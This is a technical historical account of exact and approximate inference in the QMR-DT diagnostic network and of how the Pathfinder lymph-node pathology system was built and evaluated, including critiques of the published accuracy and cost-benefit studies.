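Now add a second finding, which A causes with probability 80% and B with probability 50%, again with a leak of 1%. The same formula says that 96,442 patients lack it. To find how many lack both findings, the program multiplies the failure chances inside each disease's bracket:

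$$0.99^2\times(0.98+0.02\times0.5\times0.2)\times(0.98+0.02\times0.8\times0.5)\approx0.951$$

That is 95,091 patients. To count the patients who have both findings, start with everyone, subtract those who lack the first finding and those who lack the second, and add back those who lack both, because the subtraction removed them twice:

$$100{,}000-97{,}618-96{,}442+95{,}091=1{,}031$$

Doing the same for the 2,000 patients who have disease A gives 816 with both findings. The probability of A in a patient with both findings is therefore 816/1,031, or 79%.

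Three positive findings need eight terms: one for everyone, three for the single findings, three for the pairs and one for all three together. The general formula covers a set F⁺ of findings that are present and a set F⁻ of findings that are absent:

$$P(F^+,F^-)=\sum_{S\subseteq F^+}(-1)^{|S|}\prod_{f\in S\cup F^-}(1-\lambda_f)\;\prod_{i}\Big[(1-p_i)+p_i\prod_{f\in S\cup F^-}(1-q_{if})\Big]$$

The sum runs over every subset S of the positive findings, including the empty one. Terms for subsets with an odd number of findings are subtracted, and the others are added. Each extra positive finding doubles the number of subsets and therefore the work. An extra negative finding only adds a factor to the brackets, so the work grows in proportion to the number of negative findings.

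Heckerman also pointed out that the program can process the positive findings in order of importance and stop early. The resulting probabilities are exact for the findings processed so far, though they could change if the rest were included.

Around 1990, Quickscore took about a minute on a Macintosh for a patient with nine positive findings, which require 512 terms. Each additional positive finding doubles the time. Heckerman tried it on the Pittsburgh team's library of 400 test cases. A quarter took 15 minutes or less, so those cases had no more than about 13 positive findings. The thyroid cancer case had ten, so checking its rank exactly would have taken about two minutes.

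### Rounding errors and today's computers

Quickscore is limited by rounding errors as well as speed, because it adds and subtracts large numbers to reach a small one, which magnifies those errors. In the example with two findings, terms close to 100,000 leave a result of 1,031. Rounding each term to the nearest thousand would have given 1,000 and made the probability of A slightly wrong. With more findings, the result is even smaller relative to the terms.

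Shwe and Cooper studied a CPC case with 51 positive findings. The most probable combination of diseases their program tried had only about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of occurring together with all of the patient's findings. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors in terms close to 1 would be far larger than an answer of that size, and they could accumulate over more than two quadrillion terms. A safe calculation would need roughly 65 digits, which is possible but much slower.

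Jaakkola and Jordan ran into this problem in 1999, when they used Quickscore as one step of a larger method. It began to lose precision at about 16 positive findings. An auditor can test for this loss of precision by repeating the calculation with twice as many digits and seeing whether the answer changes. A negative probability is also a clear sign of it.

A rough calculation shows which patients are now within reach. In 1999, Jaakkola and Jordan's computer handled about 20,000 terms a second at ordinary precision. Suppose that one powerful current machine handles a million a second with 65 digits:

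| Patient | Positive findings | Terms | Time at the 1991 speed | Time at a million terms a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 23 test cases | 18 | 262,144 | 8.5 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| Largest of the 23 test cases | 31 | 2.1 billion | 8 years | 36 minutes |
| Median of the 48 CPCs | 36 | 69 billion | 255 years | 19 hours |
| Case printed in the INTERNIST-1 paper | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 million years | 36 years |
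| Largest of the 48 CPCs | 61 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 billion years | 73,000 years |

All 23 cases in the comparison with QMR can therefore be computed exactly today, as can about half of the CPCs. A thousand machines could divide up the terms and finish the 50-finding case in about two weeks, but the largest CPC would still take them 73 years. The estimate of a million terms per second for each machine could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that would move the limit by only three or four findings.

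Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per CPC on the computers of 1999. That looks too low for a true average. Their timings and the doubling rule imply millions of years for the largest case, which alone would raise the average for all 48 cases to tens of thousands of years.

### Newer exact methods

Other exact methods use structure that Quickscore does not. For example, if two positive findings have no causes in common, a program can sometimes handle them separately. Takikawa and D'Ambrosio (1999), in *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max*, rewrote the noisy-OR rule so that a program could break the calculation into smaller pieces. They tried this on QMR-DT with cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, including one with 16 positive findings and one with 20. The network was too large for their general-purpose program, partly because some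 findings had as many as 150 possible causes, so they wrote a special one.

In *Exploiting Evidence in Probabilistic Inference*, Chavira, Allen and Darwiche (2005) translated the network and one patient's findings into a logical formula, simplified it, and turned it into a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications called an arithmetic circuit. They tested this method on random networks about the size of QMR-DT, with 600 diseases, 4,100 findings and 11 possible causes per finding. On a laptop processor, building the circuit averaged 25 seconds for 18 positive findings and 1,047 seconds for 29. The time grew 42-fold, while Quickscore's work would have grown 2,048-fold.

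Running times varied widely even among cases with the same number of positive findings. With 28, the mean was 729 seconds but the fastest case took 41. The time depends on which findings are present as well as how many, so the worst case is a poor guide to how long an individual case will take. The real QMR-DT could be easier or harder to compute than these random networks, since its arrows are not spread evenly.

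A circuit of this kind only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so it avoids the subtraction that ruins Quickscore's precision. It also helps an auditor because, once built, it can be rerun with different stored probabilities in less than a second. An auditor who suspects that a link probability of 0.50 should be 0.65 could change it and see the effect on the probability of every disease.

Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011), in *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference*, also translated networks into logic. Their program gives each solution of the formula a weight and adds up the weights to get the probability of the findings. They designed translations specifically for the noisy-OR rule and proved them correct. The abstract reports speeds up to a hundred times those of the best earlier methods, and the program solved some networks that those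 methods could not solve within the time and memory allowed. Li and colleagues caution that part of the difference may come from how well the competing programs were written.

Two exact programs that use different methods should give the same answer, apart from rounding error. Comparing their results for patients whose diagnoses both can compute gives an auditor a very strong check of the calculation.

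### Estimates from random trials

For the 1991 test, the QMR-DT group used an approximate method called likelihood weighting, which works by inventing random patients and seeing how well they match the real one. Each trial has three steps:

1. The program decides at random whether each disease is present, using the disease's prior as the chance.
2. It calculates how probable the real patient's findings would be with that combination of diseases. This is the trial's score.
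3. It adds the score to a "present" total for each disease in the combination and to an "absent" total for every other disease.

After many trials, the estimated probability of a disease is its present total divided by the sum of its two totals.

In 10,000 trials for a patient with only the first finding that A and B share, about 9,604 include neither disease and score 0.01 each. About 196 include only A and score 0.505 each, another 196 include only B and score 0.208 each, and 4 include both and score 0.604 each. The trials with A account for 101 of the 238 total points, so the estimate is 43%, which matches the exact answer.

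This works poorly if the right diseases hardly ever come up. A disease with a prior of 1 in 1,000 appears in about 40 of 40,000 trials, and a particular combination of three such diseases appears about once in a billion trials. The group therefore had the program pick likely diseases more often than their priors warranted, and adjusted the scores to compensate. At first, the program favoured about 20 diseases identified by a quick preliminary calculation. After 6,000 trials, and every 3,000 after that, it shifted its choices towards diseases that had scored well so far. With unlimited trials, these adjustments would not change the answer.

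Shachter and Peot (1989) warned in *Simulation Approaches to General Probabilistic Inference on Belief Networks* that the basic method performs badly when scores vary widely from trial to trial, especially if a few are much larger than the rest. These differences matter a great deal when the number of trials is limited, because one high-scoring trial can outweigh thousands of others.

The group ran 40,000 trials per case, which took 94 minutes on average. The method gave no margin of error, so the group reran all 23 cases with different random numbers and compared the probabilities of the ten leading diseases. The overall correlation between the two runs was 0.93. It was at least 0.90 in 20 of the cases, but only 0.61 in one, that of a patient with a heart attack and 24 positive findings.

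In that case, the run the group used for the accuracy test ranked heart attack first. Someone who looked only at the rank of the correct diagnosis would have had no reason to suspect that the probabilities were unstable.

Correlation is also a lenient measure of agreement. If one run gave three diseases probabilities of 80%, 40% and 20% and the other gave 40%, 20% and 10%, the correlation would be 1, even though every probability had halved. Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991), who reported the two runs, acknowledge that agreement between runs is necessary but does not prove that the estimates are right. Both runs could miss the same important combination of diseases. On small cases, though, the group could compare the estimates with Quickscore's exact answers, and they were similar.

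The method did worse on CPCs, where the two runs often disagreed. Shwe and Cooper improved it with a change called Markov blanket scoring. For each disease, the program divides a trial's score between "present" and "absent" instead of giving it all to one. It sets the split by keeping the rest of the trial fixed and calculating how probable the disease would be, given the patient's findings. A trial without hepatitis can still contribute to the estimate for hepatitis. Markov blanket scoring roughly doubles the time per trial.

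Shwe and Cooper tested the change on two CPCs with 51 and 50 positive findings. They had no exact answers, so they used 64-hour runs of the improved method as a reference and compared 16-hour runs with them:

| Method | Correlation with the reference, 51 findings | Correlation with the reference, 50 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Improved method | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Without Markov blanket scoring | 0.83 | 0.82 |
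| Without adjusting the sampling during the run | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The comparison favours the improved method because the same method produced the reference. But the last row has independent support. In the case with 51 findings, the program without adjustment ran for 16 hours and more than 100,000 trials without finding a combination with a joint probability above about 10⁻⁵⁷. The full version found some near 10⁻⁴⁴, about ten trillion times as probable.

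Two cases were not enough to show that the improvement had solved the problem. Jaakkola and Jordan later wrote their own version, including Markov blanket scoring, and ran it twice on all 48 CPCs, with 400,000 trials each time. The two runs gave many diseases very different probabilities. They also calculated limits on the overall probability of each patient's findings. Both runs gave estimates roughly within those limits in only 24 cases, and in the other 24 at least one run was clearly wrong. Faster computers can run more trials, but a user still can't tell from a single run whether it used enough.

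### Upper and lower limits

Bounds solve part of this problem. If a method guarantees that a disease's probability is between 2% and 5%, a physician may not need the exact figure. In *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (1990), Heckerman and Horvitz planned to use bounds to choose treatments. For each treatment, they would calculate the lowest probability of disease that justified giving it. This threshold might be very low for syphilis, because penicillin has few side effects and the untreated disease is severe. The program would stop considering a treatment only if, for every disease it treats, the upper bound on the disease's probability was below the threshold.

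Henrion got bounds by searching for the most probable combinations of diseases and calculating an upper limit on the total probability of the rest. According to Heckerman and Horvitz, the bounds tighten the longer the program searches. But Jaakkola and Jordan note that Henrion tested the method on QMR-DT with patients who had few diseases, for whom Quickscore was already fast. In Shwe and Cooper's two CPCs, the best combinations had about ten diseases each, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten diseases from 534.

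Jaakkola and Jordan's own method, variational inference, replaces difficult findings with simpler ones. Absent findings are easy because their probability is a product with one factor per disease. The probability of a present finding is 1 minus such a product, which does not separate in the same way. If x is the combined strength of the leak and all the diseases present, then:

$$\log P(\text{finding present})=\log(1-e^{-x}),\qquad x=-\log(1-\lambda)-\sum_{i\ \text{present}}\log(1-q_i)$$

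This curve always bends downwards when plotted against x, so a tangent line lies above it everywhere except where they touch. Replacing the curve with the line overstates the finding's probability, but it gives each disease a separate factor, which makes the finding as easy to handle as an absent one. The program chooses the slope of each line to minimize the resulting upper bound on the probability of all the findings. A similar replacement gives a lower bound.

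For the first finding shared by A and B, the best line gives an upper bound of 11% on a true probability of 2.4%. In a patient with the finding, the simplified model gives A a probability of 28%, while the exact answer is 43%. The estimate for A is not a bound, so it could be too high or too low.

To limit such errors, Jaakkola and Jordan replaced only some of the positive findings and used Quickscore for the others. Their program started with all the positive findings replaced, tested how much restoring each one would improve the bound, and restored the 8, 12 or 16 that would improve it most.

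Only 4 of the 48 CPCs had 20 or fewer positive findings, few enough to compute exact answers in 1999. Quickscore took 27 seconds on average for these cases, and the variational method took 0.1 seconds with eight findings handled exactly. A physician would have had to read the first 23 diseases on the variational list to find the top 20 from the exact ranking. This is a very good result, though the variational method handled many of the findings in these cases exactly.

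The evidence for larger cases is weaker. Jaakkola and Jordan used long sampling runs as a reference for the 24 cases where both runs had stayed roughly within the variational bounds. To cover the reference's top 20 diseases, a physician would have needed the first 30 on the variational list, or the first 70 on a list from a short sampling run. But selecting cases by the variational bounds meant that the reference was not independent of the method being tested. The other 24 cases, probably the hardest, had no reference.

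The method can also calculate a guaranteed range for each disease's probability. Over all 48 cases, about a third of these ranges were narrow, and nearly half were so wide, covering almost everything from 0 to 1, that they were useless. The count covers every disease in the network, so some of the narrow ranges may be for diseases nobody would have considered for that patient. Jaakkola and Jordan blamed many of the useless ranges on Quickscore's rounding errors, which more precise arithmetic could reduce. An auditor can see which ranges are too wide to use, but can't tell a bad likelihood weighting estimate from a good one just by looking at it.

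### Passing messages around loops

Belief propagation computes probabilities by passing messages along a network's arrows. Each finding's message to a disease reflects how strongly it supports that disease, given the current estimates for the finding's other possible causes. Each disease combines these messages with its prior probability and sends back an updated estimate. If there is only one path between any two nodes, the estimates soon converge to the exact probabilities.

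QMR-DT has many loops because two diseases often share more than one finding. Evidence can travel around a loop and return to its starting point, where the program counts it again as if it were new. People still use the method on networks with loops, under the name loopy belief propagation, because it has been very successful at correcting errors in digital communications.

In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999) tested the method on four networks. On two artificial networks and ALARM, a network for monitoring patients in intensive care, the estimates always settled and were close to the exact answers. On QMR-DT, they used the four cases that had exact answers, and in all four the estimates for nearly every disease alternated between two quite different values. The correct probability was not always between them, and averaging the two gave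 very poor results.

Low priors were at least partly responsible. When Murphy and colleagues replaced QMR-DT's priors with random numbers between 0 and 1, the method converged in all four cases and agreed well with the exact answers for the altered network. Small link probabilities could cause the same problem. A quick test would naturally use an artificial network with random priors, and it would not have revealed the problem.

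Murphy and colleagues then tried to stop the jumping by mixing each new message with a little of the previous one. Three of the four cases settled, usually within 10 to 15 rounds, but some of the probabilities were badly wrong.

A checker can therefore test whether loopy propagation has converged. The program stops when no probability changes by more than a small amount, such as 0.0001, from one round to the next. This test would have detected the original failure, in which the estimates never stopped changing, but not the errors after the attempted repair, when the estimates were stable but wrong.

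### Learning from simulated patients

Another approach is to do most of the computation before any patient arrives. A second model, called a recognition network, is trained to estimate disease probabilities directly from findings. It trains on simulated patients generated from the original network, so their diseases are known. Once trained, it can give an answer almost immediately. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2001) tested the idea on a network built to match QMR-DT's published statistics.

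The simulated patients have to resemble the cases that physicians enter, which is hard to achieve. Each disease is linked to about 70 findings, and the paper estimates that it would cause roughly 35 of them, so a complete simulated record would contain at most a few hundred positive findings and thousands of negative ones. In the published test cases, however, the numbers of positive and negative findings are similar. Physicians evidently record a much larger share of the positive findings than of the negative ones.

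QMR-DT treats an unrecorded finding as no information, but if a physician examined the heart and wrote nothing about a murmur, there probably wasn't one. Even an exact method such as Quickscore would leave out this evidence, though it would compute the model's answer correctly.

A recognition network provides neither a bound nor a convergence test. An auditor could compare its output with exact answers for patients who have few positive findings, but agreement there would not guarantee accuracy on harder cases. Likelihood weighting agreed with Quickscore on small cases, but its two runs on the CPCs disagreed with each other.

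## Pathfinder: one expert, 13,736 judged probabilities and exact answers

Pathfinder covered a single organ, the lymph node, and assumed that each specimen showed only one disease. A desktop computer of the late 1980s could therefore calculate the probability of each disease exactly, without the approximate methods that QMR-DT relied on. It was harder to obtain the probabilities this calculation required, which came from the judgement of one expert, Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. David Heckerman, at Stanford, worked out ways to ask him for fewer.

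Surgical pathologists diagnose disease by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. General pathologists see tissue from every part of the body and often send difficult lymph nodes to a specialist, which causes delay and expense. Heckerman and colleagues cite a review of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists had to change as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. In *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (1989), Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani illustrate the danger of such errors with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors could then cure in 90% of patients treated immediately. If a pathologist mistook it for a harmless infection, the chance of a cure could fall below 20% by the time the patient came back.

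Pathfinder covered 25 benign diseases, 9 types of Hodgkin's disease, 18 other lymphomas and 10 cancers that had spread from elsewhere. It used more than 130 findings, over 100 of them patterns visible under a microscope. Each finding had two to ten possible values. Necrosis (dead tissue), for instance, could be absent, present or prominent.

In one sample consultation, a pathologist reported that follicles, the round clusters of immune cells in a lymph node, filled more than 90% of the section. The pathologist added two details about the follicles and asked what to look for next. Pathfinder suggested monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The pathologist reported that they were prominent, and the program assigned a probability of 100% to the early phase of AIDS.

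A probability of exactly 100% is possible only if every other disease has a probability of zero. For each of those diseases, Nathwani must therefore have considered at least one reported finding, or combination of findings, impossible. An auditor would want to check those zeros first because, like QMR-DT's zero priors, they rule out a disease regardless of other evidence.

### One node for all the diseases

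Pathfinder has one disease node with 62 possible values, whereas QMR-DT has a separate node for each disease. Pathfinder therefore compares only 62 hypotheses. Separate nodes for the same diseases would give 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, combinations. Findings can depend on each other without increasing the number of hypotheses.

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, describe one such dependence. In certain diseases, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the sinuses, the channels that carry fluid through the node, are partly or completely destroyed. Pathfinder 1, the earlier probabilistic version, ignored this and treated all findings as independent once the disease is known. Pathfinder 2 included arrows between findings. These invented numbers show the difference:

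| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Follicles abundant | 60% | 30% |
| Sinuses destroyed, if follicles are abundant | 90% | 80% |
| Sinuses destroyed, if follicles are not abundant | 20% | 10% |
| Sinuses destroyed overall | 62% | 31% |

Suppose that A and B are the only candidates, that they are equally likely beforehand, and that the pathologist sees both abundant follicles and destroyed sinuses. Pathfinder 1 would multiply 0.6 by 0.62 for A and 0.3 by 0.31 for B, making A four times as likely as B, with a probability of 80%. Pathfinder 2 would replace 0.62 and 0.31 with 0.9 and 0.8, the probabilities of destroyed sinuses when follicles are abundant. The products are 0.54 and 0.24, which give A a probability of 69%.

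If the pathologist reports only the sinuses, Pathfinder 2 averages over the two possibilities for the follicles, which gives the overall figures in the last row. This takes longer when several linked findings are missing, but Heckerman and Nathwani's *Toward Normative Expert Systems Part II* describes how the network could still produce a differential diagnosis efficiently. An auditor could check Pathfinder 2's results with a second exact program.

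### How the team came to use Bayes' rule

The first version of Pathfinder followed logical rules. It asked questions in a fixed order, and many were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration, which frustrated Nathwani.

The team also considered fuzzy decision theory, a method for reasoning with vague terms, but found that specialists disagreed about what their terms meant. One specialist called Sternberg-Reed cells, the large abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five in 4 square centimetres of tissue, while another used the word for one to ten. Four specialists therefore set an unambiguous definition for each value, and Nathwani decided when they could not agree. To check the probability of "rare" cells against real specimens, an auditor has to know how many cells count as rare.

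The next version borrowed evoking strengths and frequencies from INTERNIST-1. Nathwani assigned both, on a scale from 0 to 1, to each pairing of a finding with a disease. The program combined the evoking strengths using a formula from Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability theory. Nathwani kept insisting that his frequencies were much more reliable than his evoking strengths, so the team discarded the strengths and calculated new ones from the frequencies and the diseases' prior probabilities.

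One day the team replaced the formula with Bayes' rule and didn't tell Nathwani. After running several cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a paper first presented in 1988, tells this story and reports a formal test of three methods that all used the same priors and frequencies:

- Simple Bayes treated findings as independent among patients with the same disease.
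- The odds-likelihood method compared each disease with all the others lumped together. It assumed that findings were independent among patients who had the disease and also among those who did not.
- The naive Dempster–Shafer method was the formula that the team had replaced.

The Dempster–Shafer formula had a serious flaw. It calculated the belief in a disease from the evoking strengths E of the reported findings:

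$$\text{belief}=1-(1-E_1)(1-E_2)(1-E_3)\cdots$$

Two findings with strengths of 0.5 give a belief of 0.75. If a third finding never occurs in the disease, its strength is 0 and the last bracket equals 1, so the belief stays at 0.75, whereas Bayes' rule would reduce it to zero.

For the test, a pathology resident examined 26 cases with different diagnoses and listed the findings. Nathwani saw the list for each case and the results of the three methods in random order. He rated from 0 to 10 how accurately each set of results reflected his beliefs and also wrote down his own probabilities.

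Because some errors do much more harm than others, Heckerman also measured the harm. For each pair of diseases, Nathwani judged how bad it would be to have one and be diagnosed with the other. For a serious error, he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and gave the highest risk of death at which he would take it. For a minor error, such as two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, he said how much he would pay to avoid it, and Heckerman converted that amount into a small risk of death. The unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

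| | Average rating | Same diagnosis as Nathwani's probabilities implied | Average added harm (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

The averages give common diseases more weight. On that measure, using the Dempster–Shafer formula instead of simple Bayes was equivalent to an extra risk of death of about 1 in 100. Nathwani had been satisfied with the formula when he tried it on real and imaginary cases, but he rated it near zero once he saw it beside the alternatives. An expert's approval after informal testing is therefore weak evidence that a program's method is sound.

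Heckerman left out two of the 26 cases. Simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method had given every disease a probability of zero in both cases. Nathwani found the lists of findings in these cases confusing, so the resident may have misread the slides. But a pathologist using the program could have made the same mistake, and excluding the cases helped the two methods that had failed on them.

In 5 of the other 24 cases, Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood results to those of simple Bayes. Heckerman thought this was because simple Bayes counted related findings twice, which made its probabilities too extreme, while the odds-likelihood method tended to even out the probabilities and so partly hid the same error. Representing the dependencies between findings was a better solution.

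### Similarity networks: two diseases at a time

Nathwani could not draw the full network directly. A hundred findings form 4,950 pairs, and he would have had to decide whether the findings in each pair depended on each other while keeping more than 60 diseases in mind. Heckerman's similarity network let him work on small groups of diseases, usually two that pathologists find hard to tell apart.

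For example, Nathwani drew a small network to distinguish two types of Hodgkin's disease, mixed-cellularity and interfollicular. It had only three findings: the number of follicles, the state of the sinuses, and the appearance of the remaining tissue. A program called SimNet then merged all the small networks into one.

Suppose Nathwani has drawn one small network for diseases A and B and another for B and C. The first includes follicles and sinuses, with an arrow from follicles to sinuses. The second includes only necrosis. SimNet's merged network has arrows from the disease node to all three findings and keeps the arrow from follicles to sinuses. Nathwani does not have to compare A with C. He left necrosis out of the first network because it does not help distinguish A from B, so its probabilities must be the same in both diseases.

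The merged network is valid only if chains of these comparisons connect every disease to every other and some technical conditions hold. With 62 diseases, as few as 61 of the 1,891 possible pairs could be enough.

The team named some kinds of dependence that came up repeatedly. One was irrelevancy. For example, if a specimen has no small lymphoid cells, the shape of their nuclei does not apply. Another was the "mass effect", in which different kinds of cells compete for limited space, so a large number of one kind makes others less likely.

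Missing arrows are also easier to audit in similarity networks than in QMR-DT. A pathologist could check whether the small network for two diseases leaves out anything useful for telling them apart, a question pathologists face in their own work.

### Partitions: one judgement for several diseases

The merged network needed 74,854 probabilities. Heckerman's other device, the partition, greatly reduced the number that Nathwani had to supply. For a given finding, he could group the diseases in which its probabilities were the same and judge those probabilities once for the group.

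Necrosis has three possible values, so judging it separately for 62 diseases would take 186 numbers. If Nathwani sorted the diseases into four groups, he would need to give only 12 numbers, and the software would fill in the other 174. Heckerman and Nathwani report these figures for the two versions:

| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent defining diseases and findings | 8 | 8 |
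| Hours spent building the similarity network | – | 35 |
| Probabilities in the network | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities computed from others | – | 61,118 |
| Probabilities that Nathwani judged | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent judging probabilities | 40 | 39 |

The reported totals were about 48 hours for Pathfinder 1 and 85 for Pathfinder 2, although the hours listed for Pathfinder 2 add up to 82. Pathfinder 2 was the richer network but required fewer judgements, because Pathfinder 1 had been built without partitions.

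Nathwani judged 13,736 probabilities in 39 hours, or about ten seconds each. Many were probably easy, such as zeros for things he had never seen. But some were around one in a million, and nobody can judge a probability that small from personal experience. Heckerman and colleagues wrote that measuring the probabilities by experiment would have taken too much time and money.

Partitions give an auditor far fewer numbers to check, but each one matters more because a wrong judgement affects every disease in its group. A disease placed in the wrong group also gets the wrong numbers, even if the judgement for that group was correct.

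### The 53-case evaluation

Heckerman and Nathwani then tested whether Pathfinder 2 was better than Pathfinder 1. They selected more than 100 cases in sequence from those that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani, but had time to use only the first 53. They didn't exclude badly stained or poorly cut slides. A community pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani entered what she saw under the microscope into both versions. If she was unsure, she could look at the programs' suggestions or at a library of more than 4,000 images.

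Nathwani saw her findings and the two sets of probabilities, in random order and without knowing which version had produced each. He again rated how well each set reflected his beliefs. Pathfinder 1 averaged 7.99 out of 10 and Pathfinder 2 averaged 8.94, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007).

Nathwani didn't know which version he was rating, so he couldn't deliberately favour the newer one, but he had supplied the numbers for both. A high rating showed that a version had reproduced his opinion. If he was wrong about how often a disease causes necrosis, he could still give a 10 to a version with the same mistake.

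### Tracing the differences

The ratings did not show why Pathfinder 2 did better, so Heckerman and Nathwani examined every case in which they differed by more than 1.5 points. Pathfinder 2 was ahead in 12 of these cases and Pathfinder 1 in three. The improvements had the following causes, with some cases having more than one:

| Why Pathfinder 2 did better | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nathwani gave better probabilities when he could take another finding into account | 5 |
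| Partitions led to better probabilities | 4 |
| The pathologist had reported findings that depended on each other | 3 |
| Nathwani had learned more since Pathfinder 1 | 2 |
| Some probabilities were better for unknown reasons | 2 |
| Pathfinder 2 divided a disease into subtypes | 1 |

The team had added dependencies mainly to stop the program from counting related findings as separate evidence. Preventing this double counting helped directly in only three cases. More often, the dependencies helped by letting Nathwani answer easier questions. For Pathfinder 1, he had to estimate how often large lymphoid cells had cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) of each colour in a given disease. The colour depends on the type of cell, so he had to average over all the types in his head. For Pathfinder 2, he estimated how often each type occurred and what colour its cytoplasm usually was, and the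 program did the averaging.

Nathwani had also learned from testing Pathfinder 1. He had said that clusters of histiocytes, a type of immune cell, never occur in most of the diseases, but during an earlier evaluation he saw small numbers of them where he had not expected any. He looked for them in his daily work for the next year, and then gave better probabilities. Some of Pathfinder 2's advantage came from this extra year of experience, which could have improved the simpler version too.

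The case involving subtypes was necrotizing lymphadenitis, an inflammation with two forms. Kikuchi's form sometimes has no necrosis but never has many plasma cells (the cells that make antibodies). The other form always has necrosis and sometimes has many plasma cells. A specimen with no necrosis and many plasma cells therefore cannot be either form.

Suppose that the two forms are equally common, that 40% of Kikuchi's cases have no necrosis, and that 30% of the other cases have many plasma cells. Across both forms, 20% of cases have no necrosis and 15% have many plasma cells. A program that treats the two forms as one disease and the findings as independent multiplies these figures and calculates that 3% of cases have both findings, although no case has both. The 20% and 15% figures are correct, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the error.

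Heckerman and Nathwani traced one of the three cases in which Pathfinder 2 did worse to a missing table of probabilities. They illustrate the problem with karyorrhexis, the breaking up of cell nuclei, whose probability depends on whether there is necrosis. If Nathwani thought that cat-scratch disease always caused necrosis, he didn't need to say how often karyorrhexis occurs in that disease without necrosis. If he later decided that necrosis could be absent, he had to remember to add those probabilities. SimNet left this check to the user. The team tried to be careful but still made several such errors while revising probabilities. A simple program could have found them all by listing every possible situation that had no table.

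In the other two cases, Heckerman and Nathwani found the specific probabilities that had made Pathfinder 2 worse, but could not determine why they differed from Pathfinder 1's. The same was true of two of the improvements. Nathwani could not explain the changes even though he had supplied both sets of numbers. The probabilities were his judgements, and there were no patient counts behind them to show which of two values was right.

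Still, this was a more successful audit of individual results than anyone had managed with QMR-DT. Because Pathfinder's answers were exact, Heckerman and Nathwani could examine the stored numbers directly.

### Measuring the harm of wrong diagnoses

Heckerman and Nathwani again measured harm in micromorts to find out whether Pathfinder 2's extra accuracy was worth the work. Building the new table of harms took about 60 hours, more than Nathwani had spent judging the network's probabilities. For each case, Nathwani looked only at the community pathologist's findings and wrote his own probabilities for the diseases. Those probabilities and the table of harms determined the best diagnosis, and a version of Pathfinder lost points only if its own probabilities led to a different diagnosis.

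Pathfinder 1 reached the best diagnosis in 47 of the 53 cases and Pathfinder 2 in 50. The average loss was 340 micromorts with Pathfinder 1 and 16 with Pathfinder 2. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so Heckerman and Nathwani put the benefit of Pathfinder 2 at about $6,000 per case. At $400 an hour, the extra 40 hours or so of work would pay for itself after three cases.

This estimate is very uncertain. Only six cases contributed to Pathfinder 1's loss, and the published average and standard deviation imply that a single case accounted for nearly half of it. The difference between the versions was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). The price per micromort is also uncertain. Heckerman's earlier paper gives Nathwani's value as $10, which would halve the benefit.

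Heckerman and Nathwani also concluded there was strong evidence that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as Nathwani. The test could not show this, because Nathwani's probabilities were the standard and his own loss was therefore zero by definition. Pathfinder 2's loss of 16 micromorts was not significantly different from zero, which shows that it usually agreed with him but not that either was right.

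The evaluation did not use the patient's true disease as the standard, for two reasons. Experts tend to report findings that confirm a diagnosis they have already made, so both versions do well. Non-experts miss or misread findings, and no calculation can fully make up for that. In a separate study that did use the true diagnosis, these errors completely hid the difference between the two versions. Pathfinder 2 may therefore have been closer to Nathwani's reasoning without being noticeably more useful to a pathologist who misread the slides.

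### Choosing the next question

Pathfinder chose its questions by calculating the value of information, the harm a pathologist could expect to prevent by looking for one more finding. Suppose that among 100 patients with the same findings so far, 90 have mononucleosis and 10 have Hodgkin's disease. Each missed case of Hodgkin's disease does 100 units of harm, and each unnecessary cancer treatment does 20. Diagnosing all 100 patients with mononucleosis does 1,000 units of harm, and diagnosing them all with Hodgkin's does 1,800, so mononucleosis is the better diagnosis.

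Suppose another finding occurs in 8 of the 10 patients with Hodgkin's disease and 9 of the 90 with mononucleosis. The pathologist can diagnose Hodgkin's disease in the 17 patients who have the finding and mononucleosis in the other 83. Nine people get unnecessary treatment (180 units) and two cases of Hodgkin's disease go undetected (200 units). The total harm falls from 1,000 to 380, so looking for the finding is worth 6.2 units per patient. Pathfinder subtracted the cost of looking and suggested the finding with the highest net value.

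In principle, the program should compare whole plans, such as looking for one finding and then choosing the next according to the result. With 100 findings left, there are more than 10³⁰ plans. Pathfinder therefore evaluated each finding as if it would be the last, which can miss two findings that are useful only together. Gorry and Barnett had used the same shortcut in their heart-disease program and found that it did little harm. The Pathfinder team had not run a similar test, but reported that the program's questions almost always impressed Nathwani.

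The program justified each suggestion with a bar chart. In the sample consultation, the two leading diseases were early AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of follicles. The chart had one bar for each possible answer about monocytoid cells. Their absence would slightly favour hyperplasia, their presence or prominence would strongly favour AIDS, and merged cells would not change the balance. The chart also showed that looking for the cells cost almost nothing.

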